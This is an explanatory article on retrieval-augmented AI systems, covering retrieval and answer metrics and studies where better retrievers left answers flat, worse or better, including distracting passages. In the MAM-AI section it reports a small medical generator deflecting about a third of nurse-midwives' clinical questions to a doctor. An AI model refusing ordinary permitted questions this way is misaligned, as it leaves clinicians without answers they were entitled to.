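# When better retrieval comes with worse behaviour in retrieval-augmented AI systems

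## How retrieval-augmented systems work and what can get worse in them

A retrieval-augmented system is a question-answering program with two main parts. The retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question. The generator, a large language model, receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is useful because a language model's training data stops at some date and usually leaves out a company's internal files, while a search can supply recent or private material without retraining.

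Builders of these systems usually test separately whether the retriever finds good passages and whether the user gets a good answer. Better passages often lead to better answers, but retrieval scores can also rise while the answers stay the same or get worse in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. The system may state errors more confidently, report less often that it lacks the information to answer, or comply with requests it used to decline.

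### From a question to an answer

OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the documentation for a commercial search service, uses a simple example query: "When did we go to the moon?"

The system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It first cuts them into chunks. OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 400 tokens with its neighbour, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

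When the query arrives, the system embeds it as well and looks for the stored lists closest to it. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measures closeness by the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In an example from OpenAI, the sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares no words with the query, yet it has the highest embedding similarity of three candidates, at 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores highest on shared words, at 40%, but only 28% on embedding similarity. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 27% on shared words and 43% on embedding similarity. Many services run both a keyword search and an embedding search and merge the two rankings.

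This search is fast because the system embedded every chunk in advance, but it is somewhat crude because the system did so without seeing the query. A second, slower model called a reranker therefore processes the query together with each shortlisted chunk and reorders the shortlist.

Then the passages have to fit in the prompt. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, an older tool scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, gave most models at most 20 chunks and 16,000 tokens, the length of 20 full-size chunks. A passage ranked 21st was left out, however relevant it was. The system joins the remaining passages to the question in a single prompt, and the generator writes its answer.

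The generator may not use the passages well in that last step. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. The supporting text may be missing from the prompt, or it may be there but come after irrelevant passages or be scattered across a long text. A single score for the answer doesn't show which failure occurred, although a better retriever directly fixes only the first.

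Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in their survey *SoK*, contrast the single pass described here with newer "agentic" systems, in which the language model decides when to search, what to search for next and when to stop. In these systems, a different passage in the first round can lead to a different query in the second, so retrieval and generation are no longer fully separate.

### Scoring the search

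Retrieval quality is how well the retrieved passages match what the query needs. Testers score it without looking at the answer, and most measures consider only the top *k* results. Suppose the search returns the three sentences above, and one other passage in the collection also gives the date of the landing.

- Precision at 3 is the share of returned passages that are relevant. One of the three gives the date, so precision is 1/3.
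- Recall at 3 is the share of all relevant passages that the search returned. It found one of two, so recall is 1/2.
- Hit rate at 3, as *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines it, asks only whether any relevant passage appears in the top three. Here one does, so the query counts as a hit.

Testers average each measure over many queries. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains that the measures respond differently to a larger *k*. An irrelevant fourth passage would leave recall at 1/2 and lower precision to 1/4, while a relevant one would raise recall to 1 and precision to 1/2. Recall therefore never falls as *k* grows, and a team can raise it just by sending the generator more text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a common mistake, because the extra passages are often marginal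 and can degrade the answer. If a collection holds only eight relevant documents, even a perfect search has a precision of just 0.4 at *k* = 20.

*AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) compared two keyword-based retrievers, BM25 and TF-IDF, on six questions, using the same generator. Each question had ten candidate paragraphs, two of which held the needed facts. Both retrievers had a hit rate of 0.833, but BM25 had higher precision (0.500 against 0.389) and recall (0.750 against 0.583). With either retriever, two of the six answers matched the reference (0.333). Six questions are too few to rank the retrievers, but the results show that whether a team sees an improvement depends on which measure it chooses. Moving the question from after the passages to before them changed the answer scores but not the retrieval scores.

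The names of the measures are not reliable either. OpenAI's *Using file search tool in the Responses API*, a worked example for developers, reports a "Recall@5" of 0.9048. This figure is a hit rate, the share of 21 questions for which the expected file turned up, and the code sets precision equal to it. The code also takes the file names from the citations in the model's answer instead of from the search results, so the generator affects what looks like a pure retrieval score.

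A passage can be relevant to a question's topic without helping to answer the question. The Armstrong sentence is about the moon landing, so an assessor judging by topic would probably accept it, which would raise precision at 3 from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the sentence does not contain the date. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, call this the gap between relevance and utility, and point out that the standard ranking measures do not directly capture whether the evidence improves the answer. Such a passage can also draw the generator towards a wrong answer, in which case it is called a distracting passage.

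### Scoring the answer

End-to-end behaviour is what the user receives. Its most familiar measure is correctness, which is whether the answer matches the true one. Another measure is faithfulness, the degree to which the answer contains only what the retrieved passages support. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) computes faithfulness by having one language model split the answer into elementary statements and another check each statement against the passages. The score is the share of statements that pass. A language model used for grading is called an LLM judge, and LLM judges also make mistakes.

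Correctness and faithfulness can easily diverge. If a retrieved passage dates the first crewed Moon landing to 1968, an answer that repeats the error is faithful but wrong, while an answer of 1969, drawn from the generator's training, is correct but unfaithful. A disagreement like this between a document and the model's training, or between two documents, is called a knowledge conflict. Correct answers without support are not rare. *RAG-X* (2026) reports a test on medical guidelines in which the system answered 71% of questions correctly but retrieved the needed passage for only 57.6%, so it answered at least 13% of questions correctly without that passage.

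Abstention and refusal also matter here. A system abstains when it withholds an answer because the question has none or the evidence is too thin. It refuses when it declines because an answer would be harmful. Users can hardly tell the two apart, because both may read as "I can't help with that". More abstention or refusal is not automatically better. The abstention check in *AuditKIT* gives credit only when the system abstains exactly where the question is unanswerable, so a system that always abstains fails it.

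Retrieval scores are of almost no use for judging how a system handles unanswerable questions and harmful requests. An unanswerable question has no gold passage (the testers' term for a passage known to contain the correct answer), so recall is undefined for it. When a request is harmful, a retriever that finds exactly the dangerous instructions gets a perfect score.

### Three claims and how to test them

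People who worry that retrieval makes things worse may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often cited to support another.

One can test the claim that a better retriever fails to improve answers by replacing the retriever and keeping everything else the same. *CARA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, in which every retriever feeds the same generator, with the same prompt, generation settings and space for passages, so only the evidence differs. If retrieval scores rise and answer scores do not, the claim holds for that generator and prompt, but it may not hold for others. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) examines this by fixing one comparison between BM25 and a reranker and varying only how the generator has to answer. The test also needs many questions, because finding no difference on six questions does not rule out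 a large one.

**A better retriever makes answers worse.** This claim involves the same swap of retrievers but needs stronger evidence. Some measured behaviour must get worse by more than chance would produce, so a flat result is not enough. Average correctness is a poor measure of this because it can hold steady while abstention on unanswerable questions falls sharply.

**Adding retrieval at all changes behaviour.** *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models with and without retrieved passages. With retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Overall performance improved. The comparison can't show whether better retrieval makes models less cautious, because it didn't vary the quality of the retriever. A good retriever might reduce caution less than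 a bad one.

All three claims are consistent with retrieval scores being a useful guide. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a different paper from Zhang and colleagues' tutorial with the same main title, found that some retrieval scores reliably predict answer quality, though less so in complex pipelines. But *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) found that the query wording with the best retrieval score often does not produce the best answer.

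### Behaviour drift

Operators of deployed systems can rarely change one component while keeping everything else the same. They can, however, observe behaviour drift, which is a measurable change in a system's end-to-end behaviour between two versions or two dates, whether or not anyone intended it. The term includes improvements and applies whatever the cause of the change.

Drift after an upgrade is the easier case because the operator has a date and a list of what changed, and can put the same questions to both versions if it kept the old one. But if a company replaces its retriever and its language model in the same week, higher retrieval scores and worse answers don't test any of the claims above, because the new language model could have made the answers worse.

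A retrieval-augmented system can drift gradually without its operator changing any settings. Staff add and delete documents, users start asking about different things, and suppliers replace components. In OpenAI's file search, for example, the default ranker setting is "auto", which OpenAI defines as the latest available ranker, so the order of the passages can change for a customer who has changed nothing. Customers can name a dated version instead. When a system drifts this way, the operator has no old version to rerun. Unless somebody saved earlier questions, passages and answers, the only evidence may be a slow decline in average scores, which could have several causes.

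### An invented example

Simple arithmetic with made-up numbers shows how a retriever upgrade can do harm. Suppose a system handles 1,000 test queries before and after its owner installs a better retriever. A response is "acceptable" if it does what the owner wants, which is to answer correctly where possible and abstain where the evidence is missing.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
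| Gold passage found | 60% | 70% |
| Acceptable when found | 85% | 78% |
| Acceptable when not found | 20% | 8% |
| Acceptable overall | 59% | 57% |

Write *h* for the share of queries where the system finds the gold passage, *a* for the acceptable rate when it does and *b* for the rate when it does not. Then:

overall = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

Before the upgrade, the total is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.59. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.57. If *a* and *b* had not changed, the better retriever would have raised the total to 65.5%, but their fall lowered it by 8.5 points. The retrieval score measures only *h*, so it would be 70% whether the total was 57% or 65.5%.

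Leaving *b* out of the formula can be misleading. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) analyses RAG accuracy on the assumption that the generator never answers correctly from wrong passages, which leaves only *h* × *a*. On the invented figures, that product rises from 51% to 54.6%, so the upgrade looks like a success. But the assumption is too strong for real systems. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient. A cautious system can also behave acceptably by abstaining, which a measure of correctness alone does not credit.

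The two rates can mislead because the upgrade also changes which queries fall into each group. Suppose the new retriever finds the gold passage for 100 extra queries and loses none, and that 56 of those 100 already had acceptable answers. The "not found" group then shrinks from 400 queries with 80 acceptable answers to 300 with 24, so its rate drops from 20% to 8% even if no answer has changed. The "found" group would then have 566 acceptable answers out of 700, but the rate in the table gives 546. In this example, the upgrade therefore leaves 20 fewer acceptable answers, and the whole loss is on queries where the retriever found the gold passage. With a different mix of queries, the loss could be elsewhere, and the owner can locate it only by comparing the old and new answers query by query.

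## Experiments that put a better retriever into the same system

The most direct way to learn how a better retriever affects a system's answers is to install one and change nothing else. Any change in the answers beyond random variation must then come from the passages. Other comparisons are less conclusive. Two finished products differ in many ways besides their retrievers. Within a single product, answers tend to be better on questions where the search went well, but those questions may also be easier.

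Swapping the retriever can still give misleading results. The new retriever may be better on a retrieval benchmark but no better on users' questions. Or the generator may have learned to work with the old retriever's passages, which puts the new one at a disadvantage.

### A medical assistant for nurse-midwives

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes several component swaps in a question-answering app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where internet connections are unreliable. The app runs entirely on an Android device. An embedding model picks three passages from a store of 63,650, cut from 87 clinical guideline documents. A small generator, Gemma 4 E4B (about four billion parameters, or 4B), then writes an answer that cites them. The app is a research prototype, and LLM judges gave all the scores.

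Ren replaced the app's first embedding model, Gecko, with the newer EmbeddingGemma and tested both on 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya. A judge graded each retrieved passage from 0 to 6. With grades of 3 or more counted as relevant, precision rose from 0.270 to 0.396. The answer score was key-fact recall, the share of the key facts in an expert's reference answer that the response contained, with half credit for partial mentions. It was 0.125 with Gecko, 0.126 with EmbeddingGemma and 0.178 with no retrieval.

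The better embedder therefore left answer quality about the same, and adding retrieval lowered it. The drop is not evidence against the new embedder, because quality fell just as much with the old one.

The original prompt might have hidden a benefit of the better retriever. With that prompt, the generator referred the user to a doctor on about a third of the questions, and retrieved passages can't improve such an answer. Ren wrote a new prompt to address the user as a clinician and ask for concrete treatment before any referral. This cut the evasive answers to about 3%. Ren then reran the comparison.

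| Key-fact recall on the Kenyan cases | Original prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Old embedder | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| New embedder | 0.126 | 0.279 |

The new embedder is now ahead by 0.011, but that is too little to count as a gain, because two runs of the same configuration under the original prompt differed by 0.013. The system without retrieval leads by about 0.05, which is well outside that range and hardly changed with the prompt. Under the improved prompt, about 16% of answers were harmful with either embedder and without retrieval.

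Ren also trained two rerankers on about 159,000 graded pairs of questions and passages and ran them on the old embedder's results. On a benchmark of clinical questions about the same guidelines, they raised precision from 0.485 to between 0.72 and 0.79. On the Kenyan cases, precision was between 0.24 and 0.28, about the same as with the old embedder alone, and key-fact recall stayed at 0.12. Ren presents this as further evidence that better retrieval does not lead to better answers. It is weaker evidence than the embedder swap, because retrieval had not improved on the cases where Ren scored the answers. It does show that a large benchmark gain can disappear on the questions a system will actually face. Ren left the rerankers out of the app.

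Retrieval also lowered scores more for larger generators. On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, adding passages lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4B generator and by 0.10 for a 33B one. The second drop is large, since models of roughly that size scored about 0.26 without retrieval. Ren attributes the difference to larger models having already learned most of the relevant medicine, so that the passages add little new information and some distraction. If so, the larger models are a poor test of whether the passages would help a generator that lacks the knowledge.

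### Why the better passages did not help

Ren mostly blames the small generator, which often gives vague answers even when it receives a suitable passage. In support, Ren pooled the top 20 results from seven retrievers and found at least one relevant passage for 96.5% of the Kenyan cases, so the corpus usually contains something useful.

The generator receives only three passages, though, and on these cases the new embedder's selections averaged 2.13 on the six-point scale, up from 1.44 but still below the threshold for relevance. A precision of 0.396 means that, on average, about 1.2 of the three passages contained something useful, compared with 0.8 before. Because most of the passages were still poor, the swap can't show how the generator would respond to consistently good ones.

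Ren acknowledges that the passages are often on the right topic but don't give the dose or the next step. The precision score depends on the topic, while key-fact recall depends on those specifics. The corpus also has gaps that a better embedder cannot fill. For 10.6% of the cases, none of the seven retrievers found a passage with complete and specific content. Because the prompt has room for only three passages, it may also contain just a fragment of a long treatment protocol.

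One pair of queries shows how much the retrieved passages can affect the answer. Both describe a 20-year-old woman in the second trimester of her first pregnancy and ask about treatment. One uses the term "severe nausea", and the other uses "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. For the first wording, the retriever found a section on managing the condition, and the answer named three anti-nausea drugs, corticosteroids and a full set of tests. For the second, it found the definition section of the same source, a study exercise, and a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one. The answer recommended an antiemetic, also unnamed, and listed fewer tests.

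This is one pair, chosen to illustrate a point, so it can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that the generator does make some use of its passages. In a separate test where Ren supplied gold passages, the same generator contradicted them or added unsupported claims in only 2.6–3.6% of its answers. It appears to follow its passages closely, whether they help or hurt its answers. Ren doesn't settle how much of the problem comes from the generator and how much from the passages, but proposes testing this by training the small generator to use retrieved text well, then running it again with live retrieval. If retrieval then improves the answers, poor use of the passages was the cause.

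### Generators trained on another retriever's passages

In an older experiment, a better retriever did make answers slightly worse. In *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?*, Yang and Seo (2020) used systems whose generator, then usually called a reader, had been trained on the output of one particular retriever. They improved a well-known retriever, DPR, by teaching it to imitate the reader's ranking of passages. On Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions, the share of questions with an answer in the top 100 passages rose from 85.4% to 88.2%.

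When Yang and Seo swapped in the new retriever without retraining the readers, the best exact-match score (the share of answers identical to a reference answer) fell from 41.5 to 40.9. It also fell from 56.8 to 56.1 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 44.1 to 42.9 in a second system. After a few rounds of retraining on the new retriever's passages, the readers scored slightly higher than before the swap, at 42.1, 57.0 and 44.5. Yang and Seo noted that even these gains were not proportional to the improvement in retrieval.

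The loss appeared only when DPR's reader read many passages and had to choose among them. When it was given only the top passage, its score on Natural Questions rose by about five points, with or without retraining.

Today's large language models can handle many kinds of text, so most should be less sensitive to a change of retriever. But a team that fine-tunes its generator on its own search results could recreate the problem.

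*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in systems that train the retriever and generator together. It compares a new method, JSA-RAG, with standard joint training and an existing variant called VRAG. On TriviaQA, VRAG's retriever put the right passage first for 36.8% of questions, against 36.0% for the standard method, but the VRAG system's exact-match score was lower, at 72.3 against 72.8. Cao and colleagues describe this as the retriever improving while the generator declined.

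They say the same of MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, but the evidence there is thin, since one measure of word overlap with the reference answers fell by 0.09 points and another rose by 0.16. On both datasets, the systems differ in more than the retriever, because each method trains its own generator. A follow-up in the same paper suggests the generator was the weak part. When Cao and colleagues froze the retrievers and trained the generators further, on ten passages at a time, VRAG scored 75.5 on TriviaQA, overtaking the standard method's 74.8. JSA-RAG itself improved both retrieval and answers on every dataset they tried.

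### Upgrades that raised accuracy

In contrast to these flat and negative results, a better retriever helped a great deal in several experiments, including with some of the strongest generators of their time. The clearest example is *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly to answer obscure questions that need several pieces of evidence. It has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each agent ran once with the keyword retriever BM25 and once with a strong embedding model, Qwen3-Embed-8B. In the table, recall is the share of the evidence documents that the agent found over its whole search.

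| Agent | Recall, BM25 → embedding (%) | Accuracy, BM25 → embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.7 → 79.0 | 55.9 → 70.1 |
| o3 | 56.6 → 73.2 | 49.3 → 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0 → 50.8 | 15.5 → 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4 → 36.9 | 14.6 → 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8 → 35.3 | 19.0 → 28.7 |

Every agent in the study became more accurate, including those not shown here. For most of them, accuracy rose less than recall. GPT-5 gained 14 points in accuracy and 17 in recall, while Opus 4 gained 21 in accuracy and 28 in recall. GPT-4.1 gained about equally in both. Accuracy could have risen much further, since GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence documents directly.

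Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, used the same questions with smaller open models and found that accuracy can also rise by more than recall. With the agent gpt-oss-20b, adding a reranker to BM25 raised recall from 0.616 to 0.716 and accuracy from 0.572 to 0.689, and reduced searches per question from 31.0 to 27.6. A good early result can spare the agent a series of fruitless queries, so the benefit of a better retriever may build up over the search.

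The most recent frontier result is harder to interpret because *CORE* (2026) changed how the agent manages the text it has read as well as the search system, so the gains can't all be attributed to the retriever. On a collection of 553 million documents, GPT-5.4 reached 68.4% accuracy with the new system, against 56.1% with a rival system called OpenResearcher. On the original small collection, the lead was only 3.5 points. Good search seems to matter more in larger collections.

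Reranking also helped in simpler systems that search only once. *Re³Rank* (2026) used questions about long conversations and passed the generator three of 50 candidate excerpts. Choosing the three with a good reranker raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 16 to 19 points, while switching generators changed the score by at most two points. In Ren's tests, the size of the generator mattered most. The results probably differ because a model may have learned during training how to treat nausea, but is unlikely to have learned what two people said in a particular conversation.

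More ordinary upgrades bring smaller gains. *Better Together* (2026) improved retrieval for 200 business questions by merging the results for the original query with those for a rewritten one. GPT-4.1's F1 score rose by 2.5 points, from 28.2 to 30.7 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.9 to 4.1). A selective version that rewrote only 75 of the queries did almost as well. The score rose by 4.8 points on those 75, and the answers to the other 125 hardly changed.

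In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), every reranker raised the average score on deep-research tasks, from 54.0 to between 56.1 and 60.1. On five simpler question-answering benchmarks, a standard reranker raised the average from 34.3 to 36.4 but lowered the score on one from 31.0 to 28.0. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared an embedding search with and without a reranker in 20 combinations of language model and prompt length. The reranker improved accuracy in 15, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in two. Each combination had only eight questions, so one answer changed accuracy by 12.5 points, and the two losses are weak evidence of harm.

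### Where the gains run out

One reason for the mixed results is that the generator receives several passages. If a useful passage moves from fourth place to first, retrieval scores that depend on rank go up, but the passage was in the prompt either way. *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests reranking on ambiguous factual questions with Mistral, a small older generator. With one passage in the prompt, reranking raised the exact-match score from 36.3 to 43.2. With ten passages, the score was 47.2 without reranking and 46.8 with it.

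*EncouRAGe* (2025) shows the same levelling-off when the reranker has more candidates to choose from. The generator, Gemma 3 27B, always received ten documents, which the reranker selected from a pool of 10 to 100. Retrieval scores improved as the pool grew, but in most of the tests answer scores stopped improving at about 30 candidates.

When two retrievers have similar retrieval accuracy, either one can lead to better answers. In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (2025), which used a mathematics textbook, the embedder with lower retrieval accuracy led to better answers when the generator saw one page (an F1 of 0.537 against 0.523) but worse answers when it saw ten (0.539 against 0.547). Differences this small are weak evidence of a conflict between retrieval accuracy and answer quality.

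What the generator has already learned also limits how much retrieval can help. *RARE* (2026) tested nine retrievers with GPT-5 Mini and sorted the questions by whether the model could answer them unaided. In both groups, accuracy was far higher when the retriever found all the necessary evidence. But on general Wikipedia questions, retrieval raised accuracy by only about seven points overall, because the model could already answer many of them.

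This may partly explain why medical questions produce so many flat results. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, ran four retrieval methods with five open models of 7B to 72B parameters on ten biomedical datasets. The choice of method usually changed the scores by no more than a point or two. On multiple-choice questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B averaged between 83.1% and 83.6% with all four. They scored only the answers on these datasets, so it is unclear whether any retriever was better than the others on these questions.

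Nourbakhsh and colleagues picked 100 research questions for which an LLM judge had approved the passages from all four methods. Llama 3.1 70B answered 41% of them correctly without retrieval, 54% with passages from a specialised biomedical embedder and 66% with passages from BM25. Qwen2.5-72B answered between 35% and 38% correctly whatever it received. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is how the generator uses evidence, although they say they did not measure this directly. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger ones may behave differently.

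Generators differ in how much they gain from better retrieval. *SciRerankBench* (2025) found that, on scientific questions, models from the Qwen and InternLM families gained clearly from reranking, while DeepSeek models gained from retrieval but little more from reranking. The subject of the questions also matters. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) varied the wording and spelling of questions and found that answer quality followed retrieval quality on Natural Questions, but only partly on a biomedical dataset.

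An average gain can also hide losses on individual questions. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (Anand, Santra and colleagues, 2026) combined four retrievers of increasing complexity with three levels of generator effort. Stronger retrieval usually helped more than extra generator effort, but the system got some questions wrong when it used a more complex retriever. For the question "Belle Gold is a fictional character portrayed by an actress of what nationality?", plain embedding search found the evidence. Keyword search and the two more complex systems, which added reranking, missed it or returned distracting text, and no level of generator effort made up for that.

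Recall and accuracy can move in opposite directions because of how testers count a hit. Meng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b search either short passages or whole documents, using a retriever called SPLADE-v3. Switching from passages to documents raised recall from 0.545 to 0.628 but lowered accuracy from 0.516 to 0.476. The agent received only the first 512 tokens of each document, while recall was scored on the whole document, including any evidence further down. The longer texts also used up the agent's memory, so it finished 82% of the questions instead of 98%, and unfinished questions counted as wrong. When the agent could open full documents, recall fell to 0.602 and accuracy rose to 0.529. The retriever was the same in all three cases, so a team that changed its retriever and its document length together could easily attribute the change in accuracy to the wrong one.

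### Accuracy and confidence

Most of these experiments measure little besides correctness. *BrowseComp-Plus* is a partial exception, because most of its agents also stated their confidence in each answer. For most agents, the better retriever reduced calibration error, which is the gap between stated confidence and how often the agent was right. GPT-5's calibration error fell from 13.5% to 9.1%.

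o3's calibration error rose from 12.6% to 16.8%, even though the same swap raised its accuracy by 14 points. The error doesn't measure whether o3 became overconfident or underconfident. It also rose for Qwen3-32B, a much weaker agent, from 57.4% to 59.8%. With ReasonIR, another embedding model that beat BM25, Qwen3-32B's error fell to 55.2%, so the effect on calibration depended on which of the better retrievers the agent used.

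## Experiments that add misleading passages beside the right one

A better retriever finds the gold passage for more questions, but it also returns different wrong passages. Researchers isolate the effect of the wrong passages by putting the gold passage in every prompt and varying only the other passages.

In an early experiment, *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) found that the performance of Flan-T5, a small model, fell by 28.6% when a retriever chose five statements for it. The retriever often missed statements that the answer depended on, so missing evidence, confusing statements or both could have caused the drop. To isolate the effect of confusing statements, an experiment has to keep the gold passage fixed.

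A better retriever may do harm because of the kind of mistakes it makes. A weak retriever returns many unrelated passages, which a generator can easily ignore. A strong retriever filters those out, so the wrong passages it still returns are the ones that look most like right ones. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is on topic and contains the right kind of answer, but it describes a different horse. Retrieval researchers call such passages hard negatives. Precision penalises hard negatives and unrelated passages equally, although some newer retrieval measures penalise distracting passages more.

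### How distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this idea into a number. They show a language model a question and a single passage that lacks the answer, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not answer the question. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is one minus the probability that the model abstains:

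DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

One example question in the study is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A language model wrote the distracting passage, which describes a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When Llama-3.2-3B saw only this passage, it abstained with a probability of 0.032, so the distracting effect was 1 − 0.032 = 0.968. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B abstained with a probability of 0.957, so the effect was 0.043. A second passage, about other Willie Nelson songs in other films, had a distracting effect of only 0.023 on the 3B model.

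For Falcon-3-3B, another small model, the first passage had a distracting effect of 1.0. The model named the wrong film even when the gold passage came just before it. The model answered correctly when the second passage replaced the first.

The score wrongly counts a model as distracted when it ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, because memory should affect those passages' scores about equally.

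Amiraz and colleagues used an embedding model to search Wikipedia for passages on 4,700 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and WebQuestions. In some runs, a reranker reordered the top 20 results. They removed every passage that contained or implied the right answer, then used seven models of 3B to 70B parameters to score how distracting the remaining passages were. Some models were easier to distract than others, but the models largely agreed on which passages were the most distracting.

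Wrong passages near the top of the ranking had the highest distracting effect, and the effect declined further down. Adding the reranker raised the average distracting effect of wrong passages in the top five places. This supports the argument, but the average covers only wrong passages, and a reranker that moves right passages up also leaves fewer places for wrong ones.

Amiraz and colleagues then put the gold passage back. They called a passage "hard" if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and "weak" if it was below 0.2. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

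| Generator | Gold only (%) | Gold + weak distractor (%) | Gold + hard distractor (%) | Lost to hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
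| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

Every loss to a hard distractor (at least 5.9 points) was larger than any loss to a weak one (at most 5.4). The 70B model lost the least, but only slightly less than the 8B model from the same family.

### Random passages and related passages

Cuconasu and colleagues had compared related and random passages a year earlier, using small models and 10,000 training questions from Natural Questions. Llama 2 (7B) answered 56.4% of the questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 42.8% with one related passage added, and 48.6% with one random passage added. With 18 extra passages, accuracy was 37.8% if they were related and 55.9% if they were random. Wrong passages from ADORE, a retriever trained to tell hard negatives from right passages, lowered accuracy slightly more than those from the ordinary retriever, to 40.7% with one passage added.

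The paper became known for showing that, in some settings, adding random passages raised accuracy above what the model achieved with the gold passage alone. MPT, another 7B model, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four such passages.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced this result and traced most of it to the experimental settings. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut the output off after 15. With these settings, the newer Llama 3 answered 14.6% correctly from the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The first score was low largely because the model printed a blank line for the answer instead of filling it in. With a clearer prompt and room for 100 tokens, Llama 2 scored 81.3% with the gold passage alone and 78.9% with 14 random passages added, while Qwen2.5 stayed at about 87%.

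Random passages therefore seem to do little harm and bring no reliable benefit. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the related-passage test only under the old settings, so the 14-point loss from one related passage may also be exaggerated. The losses Amiraz and colleagues measured are probably a better guide to the harm from related passages.

### When the prompt holds more passages

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, compared wrong passages from retrievers of different strength. On Natural Questions, the embedding retriever e5 had a recall of 0.90 for its top 40 passages, against 0.73 for BM25. They gave four long-context models increasing numbers of passages from each retriever. Accuracy with e5 rose and then fell sharply or levelled off, while accuracy with BM25 generally kept rising or fell slightly. The answers with e5 were not necessarily worse than those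 with BM25, because accuracy with e5 may have fallen from a higher peak.

In a second, more direct test of wrong passages, Jin and colleagues gave three models one gold passage and an increasing number of wrong ones from e5, from a middling retriever, from BM25 or from a random draw. Accuracy generally fell as wrong passages were added, and it fell further when they came from a stronger retriever. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard negatives. Because the gold passage was always included, the results don't reflect the better retriever's advantage in finding it more often.

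Newer models still lose accuracy, though by very different amounts. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with a clean prompt, 85.0% with a random document added and 37.4% with a hard negative added. On another set, SealQA, hard negatives lowered its score by less than two points.

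The large drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary search results, because a language model wrote these hard negatives specifically for each question, making them more like passages designed to mislead. They also were not always more harmful than random text. On MultiHop-RAG, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70.0% to 63.3% with a hard negative, but to 41.0% with a random document.

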